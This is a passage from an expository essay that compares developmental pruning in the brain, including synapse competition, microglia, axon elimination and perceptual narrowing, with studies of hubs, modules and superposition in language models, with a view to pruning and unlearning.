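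The number of connections also stayed stable with age. If a quarter of all streamlines had vanished at random, a connection with only one streamline would have had a 25% chance of disappearing, and one with five a chance of about 0.1%. Older brains would then have had somewhat fewer connections. Their stable number suggests that thin connections are spared, but the evidence is weak because tracking errors can add stray streamlines to anyone's scan, and enough of these would hide a small decline.

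The evidence therefore supports the word "preferential" better for short or local connections than for thick ones. This difference matters when designing pruning rules, because a rule is selective if it takes more from larger connections because of their size, but not if it takes the same fraction from every connection.

### What a streamline count measures

A streamline isn't a unit of wiring, although it has stood in for one so far. Rosen and Halgren estimated that each streamline represents two axons. They took the cross-sectional area of the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two hemispheres, multiplied it by the density of axons that anatomists had counted under a microscope, and divided by the number of streamlines running through the bundle.

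That ratio applies only to their tracking method. When they repeated the estimate with streamlines that another team had traced by a different method, in 972 of the same 1,065 people, the total fell from 2.4 billion axons to 0.8 billion. The median connection between hemispheres fell from about 1,300 axons to about 130. Lim's plots show between 4,000 and 14,000 streamlines in a whole brain, so each streamline must represent on the order of 100,000 axons. Losing one streamline therefore doesn't mean losing one axon, and a connection with a single streamline may still be a substantial bundle.

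Some of the error depends on a connection's length. Because the software started a streamline in every voxel, a bundle 100 millimetres long can collect about five times as many streamlines as an equally wide bundle 20 millimetres long, even if both contain the same number of fibres. Some researchers correct for this, but Lim and colleagues used the raw count. Small errors also accumulate along a path, so the software is more likely to lose long connections.

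Most of the reported loss came from short connections, where the measurements are least reliable. Rosen and Halgren estimate that U-fibres, the short fibres that loop between neighbouring patches of cortex, take up about 95% of the boundary between grey and white matter, and diffusion scans detect them poorly.

Lim and colleagues anticipated several objections:

- **Fewer starting points.** A smaller number of voxels would produce fewer streamlines, but the number did not change with age.
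- **More sharply curved fibres.** The software stops at tight bends, so fibres that became more curved could seem to vanish. Of the 128 connections common to everyone, 106 showed no change in curvature with age and 11 became more curved. Only one both became more curved and lost streamlines.
- **Myelin.** Myelin makes fibres easier for the software to find. This should raise the count, so it can't explain a fall, and Lim and colleagues note that it may have hidden some loss of axons.
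- **Crossing fibres.** Their scans assume one fibre direction per voxel and can't separate bundles that cross. They accept this limitation, and point out that the shorter scanning time suits children.

The reply about curvature is convincing, but the one about myelin is incomplete. Although myelin can't cause the overall decline, it could still distort the pattern. If long connections gained more myelin than short ones during these years, they would seem to be spared even if both lost axons at the same rate.

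Repeating the analysis with other tracking settings doesn't resolve the crossing-fibre problem either, because every version used the same scans and assumed one fibre direction per voxel. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Measuring Brain Structural Connectivity* (Calamante, 2019) lists the belief that consistent results must be accurate among the field's common mistakes.

These weaknesses matter less when comparing the same connection at different ages. If the software overcounts a connection by the same factor in a child and an adult, the percentage change with age is still correct. But sorting connections into thick and thin means comparing different connections, whose errors don't cancel. According to Rosen and Halgren, streamline counts predict the number of axons between two areas only to within about a factor of ten. Some connections may be classed as thick because of their length or because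 the software can follow their path easily.

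## How developing brains choose what to eliminate, and which abilities fade

Diffusion scans can suggest where a brain loses fibres, but not why it loses those and keeps others. In young animals, researchers can watch single axons under a microscope and destroy one to see what happens to its neighbour. Neurons first form too many connections, then several inputs compete for the same target cell, and the weaker ones usually disappear. "Compete" here means that the presence of one input causes the loss of another. These experiments don't fit the idea that development removes the most-used connections.

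### One axon per muscle fibre

The clearest case is outside the brain, at the neuromuscular junction, where an axon from the spinal cord meets a muscle fibre. *Membrane Receptor-Induced Changes of the Protein Kinases A and C Activity* (Tomàs, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) describes how several axons connect to each junction at birth but only one remains later. Most of the loss happens within two weeks.

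In *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo*, Turney and Lichtman (2012) considered three explanations for synapse elimination. Neurons may grow more branches than they can support and shed some at random, molecular labels may determine in advance which axon belongs on which muscle fibre, or the axons may compete. Destroying the stronger axon should save the weaker one only if they compete.

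They tested this in the neck muscles of mice aged seven or eight days, when about half of the junctions still have more than one axon, nearly always two. They used a laser to destroy the stronger axon at 14 junctions and left the weaker one unharmed. At first, the weaker axons covered 12% of their junctions on average. Within about a day, all 14 had grown, and 12 of them covered the whole junction.

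Weaker axons are normally about twice as likely to leave as stronger ones, so Turney and Lichtman put the probability that all 14 would have stayed anyway at less than 0.0000003. That figure is too low, because natural elimination takes several days and they checked after only one day. The axons' growth is better evidence, because a losing axon normally gives up territory. Technical problems such as a build-up of tissue ruined the experiment at 87 other muscle fibres, but those problems have no obvious connection to which axon would have survived.

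At 18 other junctions, the losing axon had just lost the competition and withdrawn, but was still nearby. When Turney and Lichtman destroyed the winning axon, the loser grew back at 10 of them. Removing the dominant input is therefore an unreliable way to cut off a muscle fibre's nerve supply, much as pruning one part of a language model can fail to remove an ability if a backup takes over.

It is less clear what makes one axon stronger than another. Activity plays a part. In *Tumor necrosis factor alpha mediates neuromuscular synapse elimination*, researchers grew two motor neurons on a single muscle cell and used light to stimulate one of them, and the unstimulated neuron's axon gradually retracted. But Ribchester, in *Some reminiscences on studies of age-dependent and activity-dependent degeneration*, questions the view that differences in activity largely determine the outcome. Costanzo,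 Barry and Ribchester (2000), in *Competition at Silent Synapses in Reinnervated Skeletal Muscle*, found that axons growing back into adult muscle could displace one another even when none of them carried signals, so an input may be weak for reasons other than low use.

### Competition in the brain

Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, lose inputs in a similar way. According to *Direct and indirect pathways for heterosynaptic interaction underlying developmental synapse elimination*, each Purkinje cell in a newborn mouse receives input from more than five climbing fibres (axons from the brainstem) of about equal strength. Over the first week, one becomes stronger than the rest. From about the ninth day, only that fibre extends along the cell's growing branches, while the others lose their contacts on the cell body.

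By about three weeks, most Purkinje cells have a single climbing fibre. In *Molecular and Anatomical Strengthening of "Winner" Climbing Fiber Synapses*, Nitta, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) examined the synapses on cells that still had several. The winning fibre's synapses had larger contact areas and more receptors than the losers' synapses, even where the two were side by side on the cell body.

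Researchers don't yet know how a strong climbing fibre removes a weak one. *Reduced GABAergic inhibition and impaired synapse elimination by neuroligin-2 deletion* sets out one hypothesis, in which a strong fibre causes a surge of calcium in the Purkinje cell, and the surge triggers a hypothetical "punishment signal" that weakens the other inputs. Weak fibres can't cause a large enough surge to trigger it.

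Yu, Gutu and colleagues (2025), in *Activity-dependent synapse elimination requires caspase-3 activation*, tested whether an inactive synapse is at risk of elimination even without active synapses nearby, or only beside them. They studied the part of the mouse thalamus that relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. When the eyes open, at about 13 days, each relay neuron has many weak inputs from the retina. By day 30, it typically has three or fewer, all strong.

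Yu and colleagues used a toxin to silence the axons from one eye. Caspase-3, an enzyme best known for its role in cell death, then became active on the receiving side of the silenced synapses. When they silenced both eyes, caspase-3 activity was significantly lower than with one eye silenced, and not significantly different from normal. Inactivity therefore had much less effect when there were no active synapses to compete with. The enzyme also seems necessary for eliminating synapses, because most relay neurons in mice that lacked it still had more than three inputs at day 30.

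A pruning rule modelled on this process would compare each input with the others that reach the same neuron, instead of applying one threshold to the whole network. It would also strengthen the inputs that remain. A muscle fibre loses all but one of its axons, but the remaining axon takes over the whole junction, so the fibre stays connected to the nervous system.

This seems to conflict with the finding that thick connections account for most of the streamlines lost after age 4. But both findings could hold, because a thick connection is a bundle of many axons, while competition takes place between individual inputs to one cell. If a thousand axons run between two regions and two hundred are eliminated by competition at the cells they reach, the bundle becomes thinner even though every lost axon was a weak competitor. Diffusion scans can't follow single axons, so they can't show whether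 this happens.

### What microglia and complement do

Microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, can engulf debris and parts of other cells. Complement proteins help the immune system recognise and remove microbes. In a widely cited account of synapse elimination, the complement proteins C1q and C3 mark weak synapses, and microglia detect the mark with a receptor called CR3 and engulf the synapse.

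Several findings support this. *Microglia across evolution* describes experiments in which mice without C3 or CR3 kept excess synapses, and the inputs from their two eyes failed to separate properly. *C3 and CD47 mediate sensory-motor circuit refinement during spinal cord development* reports that microglia in newborn mice engulfed synapses that carried C1q, another marker called CD47, or both. Yu and colleagues found that microglia engulfed fewer inactive synapses in mice without caspase-3.

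O'Keeffe, Booker and colleagues (2025), in *Typical development of synaptic and neuronal properties can proceed without microglia*, ran a more direct test in mice that lack microglia throughout life. By the tenth day, the inputs from the two eyes had separated as they do in ordinary mice. Synapse density in the hippocampus was normal, as was the layout of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. Their brains also contained over 95% less of the RNA needed to make C1q, so the results count against an essential role for C1q as well as for microglia.

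O'Keeffe and colleagues suggest several reasons why earlier experiments had different results. Deleting a gene that microglia use may leave abnormal cells that disturb development, whereas deleting the microglia leaves no such cells. Complement also affects metabolism and blood vessels, so a mouse without it may have other problems. Astrocytes, another type of support cell, may also take over when microglia are absent. The team looked for extra synaptic material inside astrocytes in the hippocampus and found none, but this doesn't rule out other kinds of compensation.

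*Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite pruning in developing mitral cells* reviews several other negative results, including an experiment in which a drug removed microglia without affecting how two types of neuron pruned their branches. The review concludes that early studies overstated the role of microglia. *Making tracks* describes an alternative in which neurons do most of the pruning and microglia clear away what is left.

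If the inputs from the two eyes separate correctly in a brain without microglia, something else must be able to determine which synapses are eliminated. Such an experiment can't rule out that microglia contribute in an ordinary brain. They may also help build synapses. *Microglia regulate nucleus accumbens synaptic development and circuit function* reports that mice without microglia formed fewer excitatory synapses in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and avoided threats differently as adults.

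### Elimination of long-range axons

Lim and colleagues found that most of the loss after age 4 was in short connections. Earlier in life, the brain also eliminates many long axons. In *Overproduction and elimination of retinal axons in the fetal rhesus monkey*, Rakic and Riley (1983) counted 2.85 million axons from the retina in fetal monkeys and 1.2 million in adults. More than a million disappeared before birth, while the inputs from the two eyes were separating.

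The corpus callosum, which connects the two hemispheres, loses even more. *Axon Overproduction and Elimination in the Corpus Callosum of the Developing Rhesus Monkey* (LaMantia and Rakic, 1990) estimated that it contains about 188 million axons at birth and 56 million in adulthood. Most of the loss occurred in the first three weeks, and it ended within about four months. Their study of a smaller bundle between the hemispheres, *Axon overproduction and elimination in the anterior commissure of the developing rhesus-monkey*, found a net loss of about one axon per second for three months. Axons that already had myelin seemed not to be eliminated.

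Counting axons doesn't reveal which neurons they came from, so De León Reyes, Mederos and colleagues (2019), in *Transient callosal projections of L4 neurons are eliminated*, traced them in mice. They injected a dye into the callosum on one side, and it travelled back along each axon to its cell body in the other hemisphere. In three-day-old mice the dye labelled nearly all the neurons in layer 4 of the touch cortex, which in adults connect almost entirely within their own hemisphere. By three weeks it labelled only a few.

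De León Reyes and colleagues injected one dye at day 5 and a second at day 30. Most layer 4 neurons contained only the first dye, so they had lost a callosal axon but survived. Because dye can leak between cells, the team also made layer 4 neurons produce a fluorescent protein, and saw their axons cross to the other hemisphere and later disappear.

At day 10, nearly all the layer 4 axons that had reached the opposite cortex lacked synaptic markers, so eliminating them probably removed potential connections rather than working ones. That makes these axons a poor model for unlearning, which has to remove something that works.

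Sensory input affects how many of these axons survive, but not in a consistent direction. When De León Reyes and colleagues destroyed the whiskers on both sides of the face, 20% of the layer 4 neurons kept their callosal axons, compared with 3.5% in ordinary mice. Cats show the reverse effect in the visual cortex. *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex* (Pietrasanta, Restani and Caleo, 2012) reports that rearing cats in the dark increases the elimination of callosal axons, and that closing both eyelids halves the number of callosal neurons. Closing only one eyelid, or causing a squint, leaves too many. A rule such as "eliminate whatever is inactive" can't explain all of these results.

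The best-studied case in human infants is the corticospinal tract, which runs from the motor cortex to the spinal cord. At first, each side of the cortex can activate muscles on both sides of the body, but later it mainly controls the opposite side. In *Evidence of activity-dependent withdrawal of corticospinal projections during human development*, Eyre, Taylor and colleagues (2001) followed this change from birth by stimulating the motor cortex with magnetic pulses and recording the response in chest, arm and hand muscles on both sides.

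*Preservation of Bilateral Corticospinal Projections from Injured Hemisphere After Perinatal Stroke* describes responses on both sides of the body as typical at birth, and same-side responses as rarer in the lower arm after 18 months. But *Mirror Movements in Acquired Neurological Disorders* notes that researchers can still detect same-side responses in healthy children under 10. Magnetic stimulation alone doesn't show whether a response fades because axons withdraw or because they become less effective.

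Children with damage to one hemisphere provide evidence of competition. *Corticospinal tract development and its plasticity after perinatal injury* argues that, because it is less active, the damaged side loses many of the axons that survived the injury, while the healthy side keeps uncrossed axons it would normally lose. In animals, suppressing activity on one side during development has the same effect.

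The timings for human axons and synapses in this table come from *Early Diagnostics and Early Intervention in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Hadders-Algra, 2021). The last row comes from scans by Lim and colleagues.

| What declines | Species | When |
|---|---|---|
| Axons from the retina | monkey | before birth |
| Callosal axons | monkey | birth to about 4 months |
| Callosal axons of layer 4 neurons | mouse | first three weeks |
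| Callosal axons | human | last three months of pregnancy to 2 months after term |
| Uncrossed corticospinal axons | human | last three months of pregnancy to about age 2 |
| Synapses in the cortex | human | mostly from puberty to early adulthood |
| Streamlines, mainly in thick and short connections | human | between ages 4 and 40 |

In humans, the elimination of these long axons is largely over before age 4, the age of Lim and colleagues' youngest participants. It is also far more drastic than the later loss of connections. The monkey callosum loses about 70% of its axons in four months, whereas Lim and colleagues' figures imply a loss of roughly 1% of streamlines a year. Axons and streamlines are different units, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The sparing of long connections after age 4 is therefore not a general rule of brain development, because the brain has already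 removed many of its long axons by then.

The loss of synapses in adolescence overlaps with the later thinning. But diffusion scans don't detect synapses, and a neuron can lose some synapses and keep its axon, so neither change explains the other.

### Abilities that fade in the first year

Infants lose some abilities as they mature. In *Cross-Language Speech Perception*, Werker and Tees (1984) tested infants from English-speaking homes on pairs of consonants that English-speaking adults find hard to tell apart. The pairs came from Hindi and from Nthlakampx, an indigenous language of British Columbia. The infants learned to turn their heads when a repeated syllable changed. At six to eight months, most could hear the difference. By ten to twelve months few could, although a handful of infants who were learning Hindi or Nthlakampx could still hear it in their own language.

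Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson (2002), in *Is Face Processing Species-Specific During the First Year of Life?*, found a similar pattern with faces. They showed infants one face until it was familiar, then the same face beside a new one. Infants who can tell the two apart tend to look longer at the new one. Six-month-olds looked longer at the new face with both human and monkey faces, but nine-month-olds, like adults, did so only with human faces.

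Psychologists call this perceptual narrowing. Infants gradually lose the ability to make distinctions they rarely need, so narrowing doesn't support the idea that the most-used abilities are lost, either. Practice can prevent the loss. In *Plasticity of Face Processing in Infancy* (2005), Pascalis and colleagues asked parents to show six-month-olds a book of individually named monkey faces over three months. At nine months, those infants could still tell new monkey faces apart.

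Some distinctions survive without practice. Best, McRoberts and Sithole (1988), in *Examination of Perceptual Reorganization for Nonnative Speech Contrasts*, found that English-speaking adults, and infants in English-speaking homes, could distinguish Zulu click consonants, which resemble nothing in English. Those that fade may not vanish entirely. In a second paper from 1984, *Phonemic and Phonetic Factors in Adult Cross-Language Speech Perception*, Werker and Tees shortened foreign syllables until they no longer sounded like speech, and English-speaking adults could then tell them apart. The adults could still hear the difference but didn't use it when listening to speech.

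Synaptic pruning and narrowing both depend on experience and involve loss, but the evidence that pruning causes narrowing is indirect, because researchers can't readily count the synapses of a living infant. Huttenlocher and Dabholkar (1997), in *Regional Differences in Synaptogenesis in Human Cerebral Cortex*, counted them in brains after death. In the auditory cortex, density peaked at about three months, but the main phase of net loss came later in childhood. In part of the frontal cortex, density was still rising after the first birthday. Narrowing therefore takes place before most of the net loss. The brain could still be eliminating particular synapses during narrowing while forming others, which a total count would miss.

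Biological maturation seems to affect the timing. Peña, Werker and Dehaene-Lambertz (2012), in *Earlier Speech Exposure Does Not Accelerate Speech Acquisition*, recorded brain responses to foreign consonants in infants born at term and infants born prematurely. The response declined with time since conception rather than time since birth, even though the premature infants had heard more speech outside the womb by the same stage. But many things mature in the first year, including myelin and inhibitory neurons, so the result doesn't show that pruning caused the decline.

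### What remains of a forgotten first language

Children adopted into another country can lose much of their first language. *Brain Imaging of Language Plasticity in Adopted Adults* (Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues, 2003) studied eight adults born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees were no better than native French speakers at picking out Korean sentences from sentences in other languages, or at choosing the correct Korean translation of a French word. In brain scans, their response to Korean was no different from their response to languages they had never learned.

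These children could presumably speak Korean when they left, but no measure in the study detected any remaining knowledge of it. *The Loss of First Language Phonetic Perception in Adopted Koreans* (Ventureyra, Pallier and Yoo, 2004) also found no advantage in distinguishing Korean consonants, even among adoptees who'd had some later contact with the language.

In *Mapping the Unconscious Maintenance of a Lost First Language*, Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014) did find a trace of a forgotten language. They scanned girls aged 9 to 17 while the girls listened for differences in tone, which distinguishes words in Chinese but not in French. One group had been adopted from China into French-speaking families at about one year old on average, and no longer understood Chinese. Their brains responded in a region of the left temporal lobe, and so did the brains of girls who spoke Chinese. In girls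 who had only ever known French, the main response was on the right. The adoptees' early experience had changed how their brains processed tone, but this is not evidence that they could recover the language.

Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2017), in *Early Phonology Revealed by International Adoptees' Birth Language Retention*, tested whether relearning was easier than learning for the first time. They recruited 29 Dutch-speaking adults who had been adopted from Korea and had no conscious knowledge of Korean, and 29 similar adults with no exposure to it. Both groups trained on three Korean consonants that Dutch speakers struggle to distinguish. The adoptees learned faster and could also apply the distinction to consonants they had not practised.

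About half of these adoptees had left Korea at three to five months, before they could speak and before narrowing for consonants usually begins. The rest had left at 17 months or later. Both groups had the same advantage, so a few months of hearing Korean had an effect that lasted into adulthood.

The adoptees whom Pallier and colleagues tested had spent years in Korea, so too little early exposure can't explain why they showed no trace of Korean. A more likely reason is that Pallier and colleagues tested what people could recognise without training, while Choi and colleagues measured how quickly people improved with it. The earlier study also tested only eight adoptees, so it might have missed a small effect.

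None of these studies measured synapses or axons. Faster relearning suggests that some of the changes made in infancy survived, but it doesn't show where they are or whether pruning removed the rest. It does show that a person can fail every direct test of an ability and still relearn part of it unusually quickly. Relearning tests check for the same possibility in language models.

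## Whether language models have hubs and modules

A rule such as "trim inside the modules and spare the hubs" can guide the pruning of a language model only if the model has hubs and modules. Fibres physically join brain regions, so the choice of network in a brain scan is obvious. A language model is a collection of matrices, so a researcher must decide what counts as a node or a connection before treating it as a network, and different decisions produce different hubs.

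### Three ways to draw the network

The closest match to a brain's fibres is a graph of the model's weights, in which each neuron and each entry of the residual stream is a node and each weight is a connection. But every feed-forward neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the stream, so all these neurons have the same degree. Any hubs or modules must therefore lie in the strengths of the connections. Weights can be negative, which the usual formulas for modularity and efficiency don't allow.

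Researchers can instead connect nodes whose activity rises and falls together as the model reads text. Neuroscientists build "functional" brain networks in the same way, from recordings of activity in different regions.

The remaining choice is causal effect, which researchers measure by ablation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a small part of the model that underlies its behaviour on one task, with connections that represent causal influence. The relevant nodes and connections can change with the input, so a circuit describes how the model processes particular inputs. Ablating every neuron separately would take too long, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients and then test the best candidates.

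Two neurons in the same layer might both respond to semicolons, though only one affects the next word. The weights don't connect them directly, because neurons in the same layer don't feed each other. They are strongly connected in the correlation network because they activate together. In the causal network, only the neuron that affects the next word is connected to the model's output.

Connections in these networks have no physical length. An engineer can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, without changing any output, so the order doesn't make some neurons closer together than others. The nearest equivalent to length is the number of layers a connection spans, but the residual stream carries a neuron's output to every later layer, and a connection from layer 2 to layer 14 needs no more material than one from layer 2 to layer 3. The most convincing part of Lim and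 colleagues' result, the loss from short connections, therefore has no clear equivalent in these networks.

### Hubs in the residual stream

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, looked for hubs in correlated activity. Their nodes, which they call neurons, are entries of the residual stream rather than feed-forward neurons. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 896 such entries. As a model processed a passage of 256 to 1,024 tokens, the team recorded every entry in one layer at every token. They set the strength of the connection between two entries to the correlation between their recordings.

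To find hubs, they averaged these networks over many passages and took the 50 entries with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of the 50 were hubs in every passage. If each passage's hubs were 50 random entries, an entry in the smallest model would be a hub in only about 6% of passages.

They then set 1% of the entries in a middle layer to zero, which is about 9 entries in the smallest model and 51 in the largest. They gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Zeroing random entries reduced accuracy by less than 1%, while zeroing the hubs reduced it by 45.4% to 69.8%.

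The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or fractions of the original score, but the models' normal scores in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) show which is correct.

| Qwen2.5 model | Normal accuracy | Reported drop | Accuracy left if the drop is in points | Accuracy left if the drop is relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 47.5% | 45.4% | 2.1% | 25.9% |
| 1.5B | 60.9% | 57.5% | 3.4% | 25.9% |
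| 3B | 65.6% | 61.6% | 4.0% | 25.2% |
| 7B | 74.2% | 66.6% | 7.6% | 24.8% |
| 14B | 79.7% | 69.8% | 9.9% | 24.1% |

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The drops must be relative to each model's starting score, and all five models ended up at chance. The drop seems to grow with model size only because larger models start with higher scores, so it isn't evidence that larger models depend more on their hubs.

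Zheng and colleagues also disabled the 1% of entries with the highest activation. Accuracy fell by at least 20%, but in every model it fell less than when they disabled the hubs. In the largest model, disabling the hubs seems to have caused nearly twice the drop.

This comparison helps answer the objection that setting an entry to zero not only removes its information but can also give later layers a value they never normally receive. Arora and colleagues mainly replace ablated values with their average for this reason. If unusual values explained all the damage, zeroing the entries with the highest activation should have done the most harm, because it makes the largest change.

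It is less clear that these entries are hubs in the sense of linking different parts of the network. If 200 entries rise and fall together, each correlates strongly with 199 others and so has a high degree, even if none connects the group to anything else. Zheng and colleagues didn't report betweenness, and they describe modularity and small-worldness in these networks as open questions. Every later layer reads the entries they disabled, so zeroing one erases what all the earlier layers wrote there. It is therefore not very surprising that some entries are indispensable, and in some models even a single weight is indispensable.

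The paper tests a pruning method that spares the hubs and removes the entries with the lowest degree. In one middle layer of the 1.5B model, removing 10% of entries reduced accuracy by 2.86%, and removing 25% reduced it by 11.73%. With 25% removed, the model still scored over 51%, compared with 30% under WANDA, an established pruning method based on activation. Zheng and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and results from pruning one layer are weak evidence of how much of a whole model could be removed.

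This approach is sensible for compression and resembles the way a brain keeps its hubs. For unlearning, neither end of the ranking looks useful, because removing the hubs destroys all of the model's capabilities and removing low-degree entries is meant to change nothing. The ranking also varies little with the subject. When Zheng and colleagues compared the average networks for ten academic subjects, every pair had a correlation above 0.9.

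They did find one entry whose value affected answers in science and engineering 3.57 times as much as answers in social science. But they found it by searching several hundred entries for such a difference, and the most extreme of them will look specialised partly by luck. To test this convincingly, researchers would need to choose the entry using one set of questions and measure its effect on another.

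### Do modules match human skills?

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used much larger nodes. Each node was a weight matrix in one of three 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna). Each layer has seven such matrices, four for attention and three for the feed-forward step.

They connected the matrices through skills. First, they listed 53 human cognitive skills, such as working memory and planning, and had GPT-3.5 select the ones needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. Then they pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded what fraction of each matrix's weights survived. Multiplying the two sets of results gave every matrix a score for every skill:

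score(skill, matrix) = Σ need(skill, dataset) × importance(dataset, matrix)

The sum runs over the datasets. Importance is the fraction of weights that survived pruning, reduced if pruning changed the model's accuracy on that dataset. Two matrices are strongly connected if they score highly on the same skills, and two skills are strongly connected if they rely on the same matrices. A standard algorithm then divided each network into communities.

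The communities of skills didn't match the categories psychologists use, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on whether two groupings put the same pairs together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Their values ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08 across all the models and pruning levels they used.

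The communities of matrices had distinct mixtures of skills, so they weren't arbitrary, but they were far from separate. Most matrices had participation coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0. A node that spreads its connections evenly over five communities scores 0.8, so many of these matrices had almost no preference for their own community. Pedersen, Omidvarnia and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the influence of intramodular connectivity in participation coefficient*, point out that the score also depends on the size and connectedness of a node's own module, so differences between individual matrices need careful interpretation.

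If a community specialised in certain skills, training it alone should be an efficient way to improve them. Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned the community that best matched a dataset and left the other matrices fixed. They also tried training all the matrices, which worked best. Training only the matched community changed its weights more than those in any other condition, but the model was no more accurate than when they trained a random set of matrices of the same size.

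This is evidence against a clear division of labour between matrices, though the test was hard to pass. The "random" sets contained the same types of matrix from only one or two layers away, and neighbouring layers may have similar functions. Matrices are also very coarse units, averaging about 30 million weights each in these models, so a skill could depend on a few neurons in each of several matrices without showing up in a network of whole matrices. Bhandari and colleagues compare the result to the brains of birds and small mammals, which they describe as having less localised functions than human brains, but they didn't analyse any animal data.

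### Communities of a few neurons

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched at the level of individual feed-forward neurons. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on about ten million pieces of text, and estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's most likely next token:

influence = |h × ∂log p/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of that token. The derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to the neuron, so a neuron scores highly only if it is active and the prediction depends on it.

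For each prompt, they kept the five most influential neurons in each layer. They connected two neurons if both appeared in these lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict. Without that adjustment, neurons that are influential everywhere would seem connected to everything. They then divided the network into communities at six levels of detail and kept the communities with at most 128 neurons.

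Up to this point, a community is only a statistical pattern. Shilov and colleagues tested each one on new prompts by measuring the divergence between the model's predictions before and after an ablation:

D = Σ p(t) log[p(t)/q(t)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, with p(t) the original probability and q(t) the probability after the ablation. D is zero if nothing changes. To pass on a prompt, a community had to meet three conditions in the same set of layers:

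- Switching off the community changes the prediction (D of at least 0.7), so the community is necessary.
- Switching off the other feed-forward neurons in those layers barely changes it (D of at most 0.2), so the community is sufficient there.
- Switching off both changes it (D of at least 0.7). Otherwise the layers may not matter for that prompt, and any group of neurons would seem sufficient.

The last two tests leave on 17 "always on" neurons, out of about 430,000 in the layers the team searched. Each was among the five most influential neurons in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. They are the closest to hubs of any neurons in the study, though they are defined by how often they matter rather than what they connect. Because these neurons, the attention heads and all the other layers stay on, a community that passes may not be able to do the job alone.

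One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing them gave a median D of 4.99 on a random sample of prompts ending in "an", while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median D of 0.053.

These six neurons also show how ranking neurons by importance can be misleading. With the other ordinary neurons in the six layers turned off, removing any one of the six left the average D between 0.06 and 0.07, almost unchanged. Removing the two most important together raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. A method that tested neurons one at a time would class all six as unnecessary. Other communities lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised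 D from 0.05 to 7.37.

Communities passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, and in at least twelve layers on 3.3%. In a smaller experiment, real communities passed on nearly 10% of prompts and communities with shuffled members passed on about 3%, so most of the passes aren't due to chance.

Most of these communities are far smaller than a capability, typically with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers. Shilov and colleagues had another language model label 5,281 communities by function. About 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% mostly lowered the probability of particular words. Only 4% dealt with retrieval and computation, including recalling facts and arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, but most of the labelled functions are much narrower than a capability such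 as writing code.

### How the method shapes the modules

A different method finds modules that look much more like familiar subjects. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted all the neurons in three Qwen2.5 models into groups that were strongly active on the same texts. These modules had labels such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 modules instead of 10, programming split into narrower topics, including debugging and systems software.

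But the number of modules was their choice, and the method had to put every neuron in exactly one. It chose the division with the highest value of

average activation inside modules × balance of module sizes

The second factor penalises small modules, so the method can't return a module of six neurons and leave the rest unassigned. With ten modules, each contains tens of thousands of neurons on average.

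To test the modules, the researchers tried to identify a text's category from how strongly it activated each one. With 15 modules in the 7B model, a simple classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% for modules from k-means, a basic clustering method. Many ways of dividing the neurons therefore carry information about the topic. Also, a neuron that is active on code isn't necessarily needed for code, and only an ablation can test whether it is.

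| Study | Nodes | What connects them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | residual stream entries in one layer | correlated activity | stable hubs, modules untested |
| Bhandari and colleagues | whole weight matrices | importance for the same skills | overlapping communities |
| Yu and colleagues | feed-forward neurons | activity on the same texts | 5 to 20 large modules, as chosen |
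| Shilov and colleagues | feed-forward neurons | influence on the same predictions | thousands of small communities |

### Features spread over many neurons

All these studies assign whole neurons, entries or matrices to groups. That may be a mistake if a model spreads each feature, such as "this text is in French", over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features. One vision network, for example, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) note in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that such mixtures can undermine explanations based on single neurons.

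The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, at 120 degrees to one another:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose later layers detect a feature by multiplying the two activations by the corresponding numbers in its direction and adding the results. Each feature then gives a reading of 1 when present alone. Setting the first neuron to zero erases A but also lowers the readings for B and C to 0.75. Setting the second to zero leaves A intact and lowers the other two to 0.25, so no choice of neurons removes B alone.

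*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from the simpler problem of neurons that respond to several things. Two perpendicular features can each use the same two neurons if their directions lie diagonally, and an engineer can separate them perfectly by working along those diagonals. With three features in two neurons, no choice of directions separates them all, so removing one feature always affects another.

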